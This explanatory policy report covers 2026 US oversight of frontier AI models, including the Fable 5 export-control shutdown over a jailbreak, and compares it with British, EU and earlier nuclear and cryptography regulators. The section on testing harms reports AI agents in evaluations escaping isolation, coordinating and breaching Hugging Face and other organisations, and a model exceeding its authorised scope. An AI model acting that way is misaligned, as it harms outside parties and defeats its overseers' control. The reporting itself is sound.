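Two of the three lead agencies, CISA and the NSA, had trouble getting or keeping access to Anthropic's models in the same month that they began work on the benchmark. CISA received full access to Mythos Preview only about a week after Trump signed the order, and the White House had not yet set clear rules for its use, according to DiMolfetta (2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). DiMolfetta also reported that parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, later that month amid a supply-chain dispute involving Anthropic (2026, *Parts of NSA lose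 Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

### The framework after 1 August

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the voluntary framework before the White House declared it complete on 3 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies only the benchmarking process, but the administration kept the framework private too. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

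The next day the National Cyber Director's office went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's report calls the document a current draft and mentions talk of a further meeting, so the parties may still have been working out details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would see the text. Outsiders could not tell whether allied governments might qualify as trusted partners.

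The framework's scope is known only from unnamed people familiar with it, who told the Journal that it covers only closed American models, which the developer runs on its own servers or sells access to. Open-weight models are exempt, and officials told the companies that the exemption included Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

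Despite the exemption, the government can download and test open-weight models after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But criminals can download them at the same moment, so defenders lose the head start that the order was meant to give them. The developer also can't take back the weights once they are out, so losing the weeks before release does more harm than it would with a closed model.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended a light approach at a security conference in Las Vegas. He wanted a flexible structure that encouraged companies and the government to share information, and he argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. A flexible framework can change faster than a regulation, but it is harder to tell whether officials are applying it consistently when its text is private.

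### Who has joined, and what CAISI does

The White House does not appear to have published a list of participants. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants, though taking part may mean little more than attending meetings and seeing the document. The Journal's sources expected the framework to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google most, and thought Meta and SpaceX might not have to submit anything. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) found that the White House had announced no agreements after the August meeting.

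Some developers had already shown the government unreleased models without the framework. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June the White House was pressing Meta to join a voluntary review in which OpenAI, Google and others were taking part. Google announced on 21 July that the government had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. These cases show that companies were willing to give early access, but not that anyone used the NSA's benchmark, which wasn't due until August.

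On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". ExecutiveGov reports that he was describing both talks with developers about carrying out the voluntary testing programme and an effort to acquire and use better AI. "All the models" is therefore a much broader category than the covered frontier models that the order asks developers to submit. For example, an intelligence agency might want an ordinary model for translating documents, even if that model were poor at hacking.

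Kosiba didn't name any companies or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model or whether the pre-release process was working yet. His statement is good evidence of the NSA's ambitions but weak evidence of what it had achieved. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) nevertheless describes the agency as having a key role in the programme.

CAISI's role is less clear. The order required the lead agencies only to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. But the Commerce Department may have had more influence than the order's text suggests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was leading the work with Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the White House had put no single department or official in charge, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a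 report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

CAISI also kept its own agreements with developers, which cover biological and chemical risks as well as cyber risks. A company with a powerful new model might therefore deal with CAISI under one voluntary arrangement and with the NSA under another. The administration has not publicly explained how the two arrangements relate, or whether CAISI's cyber tests are used in the classified benchmark.

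### Joint work in the autumn

On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary practices for AI incidents, the clearest public evidence of cooperation between CAISI and the NSA. By then the NSA had renamed its AI Security Center the Super Intelligence Security Center.

The agencies call it a "control incident" when an agent takes significant uninstructed action that breaks its operator's rules or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the term doesn't cover an agent tricked by an attacker's hidden instruction, because the agencies count that action as instructed. An unauthorised payment that Heron made on its own initiative during a test could be a control incident, but it would be an ordinary cyberattack if a malicious email had told Heron to make it.

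Developers should report control incidents and near-misses to both CAISI and the NSA's centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The civilian office and the intelligence agency have equal standing in this reporting process, unlike in the order's process for covered models. Reporting is voluntary unless another law requires it. The agencies encourage companies to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

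On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a joint statement about AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data and communications secret. American developers had recently disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed them with the companies and concluded that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*.

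NIST writes the federal government's cryptographic standards, but it was not one of the agencies that issued the statement. Those agencies urged government and industry to speed up security upgrades but did not identify the affected cryptographic systems, so independent specialists could not use the statement to check the agencies' conclusion.

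## Who has decided whether a frontier model could be released?

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw two models it had already released. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order stating that it created no mandatory licence for new models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the withdrawal as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Neither CAISI nor the NSA has the legal power to impose such a limit. The Commerce Department imposed it under export-control law, which is meant to restrict foreign access to sensitive technology.

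### Fable's first three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and patching software flaws.

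Officials were already unhappy about how Anthropic chose those partners. According to a Washington Post account that Herrera and Nolan relay, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut the company off soon after the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Gizmodo stresses that the Post relied on anonymous sources and that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman.

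Amazon's researchers found the flaw that set off the crisis, a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy brought it up during a call about something else. A source in Cai and Haslett's Politico report, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026), says that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. If the Politico source is right, officials were already seeking views on the model when Amazon warned them.

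Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met the next morning, then tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than a broad jailbreak that would remove all the guardrails, but he did not persuade Cairncross or Bessent.

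The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much warning the company had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours asking Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without details and gave the company 90 minutes, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks publicly said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

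Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### How an export rule took a model off the American market

The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. On the Commerce Department's reading, Fable's answer to a question from a French tourist in New York would be an export to France.

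The order applied to foreigners and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, which had the effect of a recall.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice from its Bureau of Industry and Security telling a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern,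 such as China and Russia.

The main legal objection is that users of Fable never receive the model itself, which stays on a server and returns text in response to their prompts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau has generally treated a "release" of technology as handing over something that reveals how it works, such as source code. Mayer Brown adds that the bureau published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think the bureau now lacks it.

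The government would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. If a Chinese developer can copy some of Fable's abilities this way, access looks more like a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing AI models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed export rules exclude finished programs. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should count for AI models and not for other software.

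The letter was also much broader than the regulation it cited, which concerns military intelligence in particular countries. The letter covered every foreign national in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it calls the worldwide reach unprecedented.

Legal experts disagreed about whether the government had the authority to issue the directive. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the authority plausible and the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

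### What the tests contributed

The Commerce letter did not detail the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. The technique in the report amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

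Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It says that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If that is right, taking Fable offline did very little to keep these capabilities from attackers.

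Anthropic was testing its own defence, so its results need outside support. More than 100 security experts and technology executives gave some support in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They similarly argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". Both the official and Anthropic could be right. The NSA may have confirmed that the bypass worked, while Anthropic argued that it gave an attacker nothing new. Settling the dispute would have required running the same tasks on Fable and its competitors and publishing the comparison. As far as public accounts show, the government has not produced one.

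CAISI was well placed to do that work. According to Transformer, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials on the Monday after the shutdown. But the tests CAISI seems to have run before the shutdown apparently had little influence on the decision.

CAISI may have had more effect on the model's return. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's paraphrase, not a published CAISI finding. If it is accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate, though they may have reached that view only after 12 June.

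Some members of Congress also wanted to know about the evidence. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked who had evaluated the model, whether Commerce had held every model to the same standard, and whether it had followed the 2018 act's notice process for emerging technologies. They also asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore access. Lutnick had signed the order, so the question implies that they doubted the decision was really his.

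### Who wanted what inside the administration

Transformer describes the shutdown as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, in which Lutnick seems to have had less sway than Bessent, Wiles and Sacks. The NSA reportedly wanted controls early. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, appears to have been a leading figure in both taking the models down and bringing them back. He and Cairncross pressed Amodei to withdraw Fable on 12 June, and he and Wiles later pushed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, argued for terms friendlier to industry and closer to Sacks's views.

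Officials gave several reasons besides the jailbreak. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a fear that China might copy the model by distillation. Other officials complained that Anthropic had released Fable without waiting for the government to set up the process in the June order, although that process was voluntary. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". Sacks denied that the decision had anything to do with Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

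Most of this account comes from anonymous sources. Cai and Haslett relied mainly on two administration officials and a senior White House official. Herrera and Nolan spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides, and relied on the Post for the NSA's lobbying. The firm evidence is limited to Lutnick's letters, Anthropic's two statements and Sacks's public posts. These establish the dates, the power used and who signed, but not who persuaded whom. Officials who describe a chaotic decision also have reasons to shift the blame for it.

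### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks ended two days later without a deal. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

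Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding, so someone who asks Fable for help with an ordinary bug may get an answer from an older model instead.

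Lutnick wrote in his letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic itself promised government partners more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for testing. The June order had included a request that developers voluntarily give early access. Anthropic made its promises while two of its best models were under a licence requirement or just after that requirement ended.

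The episode also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four things: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first of these. If the government had had a standard like this, both sides on the 12 June calls would at least have been arguing about the same question.

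### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. It had shown the government what the model could do, and the government had asked for a limited release. Mayer Brown, without naming OpenAI, quotes its statement that it had told the government which partners were participating. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* calls the partners "government-approved". This is a much stronger claim, because it implies that OpenAI needed the government's permission to include them.

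OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seems to have thought it was closer to permission. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), he wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards broader availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

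No public order compelled OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and it could in principle have refused. But the refusal would have come two weeks after the government forced a competitor, Anthropic, to take models offline in one evening. The Congressional Research Service suggested in July that Congress might consider how the Anthropic suspension affects industry's compliance with the voluntary order. The GPT-5.6 delay is probably the clearest example of why that question arises.

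The administration later approved GPT-5.6, and Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved in both the delay and the approval. It is not publicly known which official had the final say. Because there was no formal decision, OpenAI had nothing to appeal.

### The supply-chain-risk designation

The government had already acted against Anthropic over a contract. The Department of Defense wanted terms that let it use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted exceptions for controlling autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. When they failed to agree, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. No American business had received that designation before, according to Herrera and Nolan.

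The designation barred the military from using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. It didn't stop Anthropic from selling to anyone else, so it restricted who could use the models without blocking their public release. The designation came from a dispute over what the military could do with the models, not from a test result.

Anthropic went to court and by June 2026 had won a preliminary injunction that kept the sanctions from taking effect, according to EFF, a civil liberties group that had filed a brief supporting the company. A preliminary injunction applies while the case continues and does not finally decide whether the government acted lawfully. Practical problems also continued, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month.

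| Case | Power used | Who decided | Evidence available | Means of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Export controls, through a letter to one company | Lutnick signed; unnamed sources also give Bessent, Cairncross and Wiles a large part | Amazon's jailbreak report, which the NSA reportedly checked; CAISI's tests | Licence application, negotiation or a lawsuit; a customer sued |
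| GPT-5.6 | A request, with no binding order made public | OpenAI, at the administration's request | OpenAI's preview of the model for the government | No formal route; OpenAI could have refused |
| Supply-chain-risk designation | Power over federal purchasing | The Department of Defense, alongside a wider order from the administration | A disagreement over contract terms | A lawsuit, which produced a preliminary injunction |

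The two binding decisions came from powers over exports and purchasing, which neither CAISI nor the NSA's testing programme has. The NSA's check may have hardened officials' views on 12 June, and CAISI's tests may have helped to reopen access. But nothing required the decision-makers to wait for a test or to explain why they disagreed with its result.

### When testing itself caused the harm

These decisions all concerned finished models, but that summer models also did damage while developers were still testing them. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed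 that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

A review before release is poorly suited to preventing accidents like these, because the early access in the June order begins only shortly before a model's release, and an agent can escape from a test well before then. To prevent such escapes, an overseer would have to inspect how developers contain their tests, and no federal body had that job.

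The incidents strengthened the case for binding rules. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation that month, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Trump rejected new guardrails the same month.

Developers also held models back themselves. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

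### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The administration again relied on voluntary commitments in the White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord commits them to audits, internal controls and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but a company could carry on without breaking the law even if an auditor found that its tests were poorly contained.

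The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced five days later, puts civilian and security officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its report on AI's risks is due by about 1 February 2027. Its job is to coordinate federal AI policy, but that role does not by itself give it the power to stop a release. Unless Congress changes the law, a future order like the one of 12 June would still need a department with its own legal authority, such as Commerce.

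The October practices, the main federal guidance on AI incidents that autumn, came from CAISI, the NSA and CISA, not the Force. The Force's report may be an early sign of whether Clayton wants to give those testing bodies a formal part in release decisions or leave them to the officials who made them in June.

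## How have other governments and earlier regulators divided this work?

Federal testers had no formal say in the administration's decision to take Fable offline. Britain also separates testing from decisions, but it spends far more on testing. The European Union gives both jobs to one regulator. Two older American cases are also relevant. The Atomic Energy Commission regulated an industry it was supposed to promote, and NIST worked with the NSA on encryption.

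### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry. AISI says it tests leading AI systems before their release, helps developers make them safer, and informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It has no regulatory powers, so it can't block a release or fine anyone.

The institute is a civilian office, but it has close ties to the intelligence agencies and has hired security experts. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. The institute's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the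 institute's roughly 100 employees include weapons inspectors, public health researchers and people from the intelligence agencies.

Transformer puts the funding of the British institute, AISI, at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. CAISI has about $15 million this year, so AISI's funding would be a little under $90 million. The gap in spending on testing itself may be smaller, because some of the British money goes to outside researchers, in grants that AISI puts at more than £15 million.

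In a spring 2026 test, the institute's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking tips from it. The team shares such findings with the developers, who try to fix the problem and report back.

The attack took specialists six hours of effort. An amateur would probably need longer, but could copy the method quickly if someone published it. The six-hour figure doesn't show how useful the tips were to an attacker.

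The institute publishes a Frontier AI Trends Report and assessments of particular models, including one of Kimi K3 that it wrote with CAISI. Transformer argues that the institute has more influence within its own government than CAISI has in Washington, partly because its work informs other regulators' rules.

The comparison with the United States has limits. Most of the leading developers are American, so the British government rarely has to decide what to do when a test threatens one of its own largest companies. Transformer also doubts that Washington could simply copy the institute, because the two governments work so differently. Still, Britain's experience is decent evidence that a civilian office can get early access to models, employ people from the intelligence agencies and publish results without the power to compel developers, though it is much weaker evidence about what happens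 when a developer refuses.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

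In the EU, developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a global turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The European Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

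So far the office has mainly requested information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests in August. In the first, the office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

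The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer gave the office its first difficult case. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. That may overstate the Commission's action, since according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* it had only requested information and had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

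The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which kinds had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture.

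She told reporters that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. This is a problem for any reporting rule, including the voluntary American one from October, because developers can report only the incidents they notice.

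It is also unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Some legal experts think the exemption applies here. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the office could act after an escape but might be unable to inspect the test beforehand.

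By late November there was still no public report that the office had evaluated a frontier model, ordered a correction or fined a developer over safety. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask the office to follow up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want it to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the Act's most demanding duties depend largely on what developers declare about themselves. If they are right, the office has the powers that the British institute lacks but does not yet have enough of the institute's capacity to test models.

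Four months is too short to call the arrangement a failure. The Commission said it planned a "constructive dialogue" with developers (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), so a slow start was its stated policy. The Commission also faces pressure that an American regulator would not. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

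The Commerce Department removed Fable from the market in one evening on disputed legal authority. The AI Office has clearer authority over developers but has moved much more slowly. Its requests to them must state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, which makes them easier to challenge than a phone call from the White House.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

In 1946, after a dispute over whether soldiers or civilians should control nuclear technology, Congress created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took over the Army's wartime bomb programme and spent much of its effort making nuclear weapons, so civilian control did not make the work less military.

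The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors. It also made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a nuclear power industry and regulating that industry's safety. These jobs could conflict, because a strict safety rule would raise the cost of the reactors the commission was trying to get built.

A dispute over emergency cooling shows how this worked. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. The commission issued interim rules for these systems anyway, and at public hearings that began in 1972, experts from its own staff and laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were adequate.

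The conflict also affected research. The commission's reactor development division controlled much of the money for safety research, so the regulatory staff depended for evidence on colleagues whose main task was to develop new reactors.

By 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission had few defenders. Critics argued that it could not regulate an industry it was promoting, and after the 1973 oil embargo the White House also wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave licensing and safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Research, promotion and the weapons programme went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

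The split ended the formal conflict of interest. The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, and regulation no longer competed with reactor development for one agency's budget. But many of the same people kept regulating the same companies, and their habits were slower to change.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. A similar incident at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant in 1977 had caused no serious damage, but the NRC had not made sure that other operators learned from it. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, concluded that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes. It also found that some of the old outlook of promoting nuclear power had survived the split.

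The 1974 act left out the nuclear weapons plants. The agency that ran them continued to oversee their safety, and several became badly contaminated. Congress did not set up an outside safety board for them until 1988, and that board makes recommendations instead of issuing licences.

Critics have also made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no stake in nuclear power has too little reason to approve new reactors. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power. High construction costs and weak electricity demand also held back new reactors, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the split caused.

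The nearest equivalent today is CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, Defense or State departments for that reason. The comparison is loose because the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse a reactor a licence, while CAISI can only test and advise. A conflict of interest at Commerce would therefore mainly affect which tests CAISI runs, what it may publish and whether anyone acts on the results.

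### NIST, the NSA and Dual_EC_DRBG

Companies around the world use the encryption standards that NIST writes for civilian federal systems. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which has far more cryptographers. But the NSA is also an intelligence agency, so it can benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about.

In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four ways to generate the random-looking numbers that computers use to make secret keys. The NSA had contributed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys and read the messages they protect.

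Dual_EC_DRBG uses points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object with a useful property. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. The generator has a secret internal number, s, and two public points, P and Q. At each step it does two calculations, where x(…) means the first coordinate of a point:

output = x(s·Q), with the first 16 bits removed

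next secret number = x(s·P)

This is safe if nobody knows how P and Q are related. But whoever picks the points can start with Q, choose a number d and set P = d·Q. Then s·P = d·(s·Q). An eavesdropper who knows d can take one output and try the 65,536 possible values of the missing 16 bits to recover s·Q. Multiplying that by d gives s·P, which reveals the next secret number. The eavesdropper can then predict every later output.

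Cryptographers pointed out this possible trapdoor in 2005, before NIST published the standard. In 2006 researchers found a second problem, a slight statistical bias in the output. Discarding more bits of the output would have fixed the bias. It would also have made the trapdoor impractical to use, because each extra bit discarded would have doubled the number of guesses an eavesdropper needed. The NSA argued that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

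NIST added a method for generating other points but kept the NSA's as the default and required them in products submitted for its official validation. The Defense Department was already using the algorithm. NIST's staff thought a trapdoor unlikely, and they had no elliptic-curve specialist at the time.

In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme to weaken commercial encryption. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the algorithm Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST dropped it from a revised draft of the standard in 2014, but *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015), by a NIST cryptographer who had worked on the standard, described the removal as still in progress in early 2015.

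### What is proven and what is inferred

It is mathematically certain that whoever chose the points P and Q could have built in a trapdoor. It is also well established that the NSA supplied the points and that NIST knew of the risk and left them in. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) includes NIST's own admissions about this and reports from a panel of outside experts.

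The claim that the NSA chose the points so that it would know d is an inference. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, called a trapdoor "highly likely". He based this on the NSA's conduct during the drafting and on a leaked document that listed influencing standards among the programme's goals. The review did not produce d or a record of the NSA choosing it, and Kelsey described the trapdoor and its use in the field as allegations.

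Felten also thought that NIST had acted in good faith. Its staff asked whether they believed the algorithm had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. They could easily have settled the matter by publicly generating new random points for the algorithm.

It is hard to say how many people the algorithm harmed. More than 50 validated products included it, but they may not have used it much. However, some versions of a popular software library from the company RSA used it by default. According to Threatpost, Ron Rivest, an MIT cryptographer on the panel, thought the damage to users might be small but the damage to NIST's credibility was considerable.

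The NSA's advice has also made standards stronger. In the 1970s the agency helped change the internal design of the Data Encryption Standard, and outside researchers learned only much later that the changes protected it from a powerful attack. But the NSA pushed for a shorter key in the same standard, which made it easier to break. NIST needed enough expertise to tell good advice from bad, because always accepting or always rejecting the NSA's advice would not have solved its problem.

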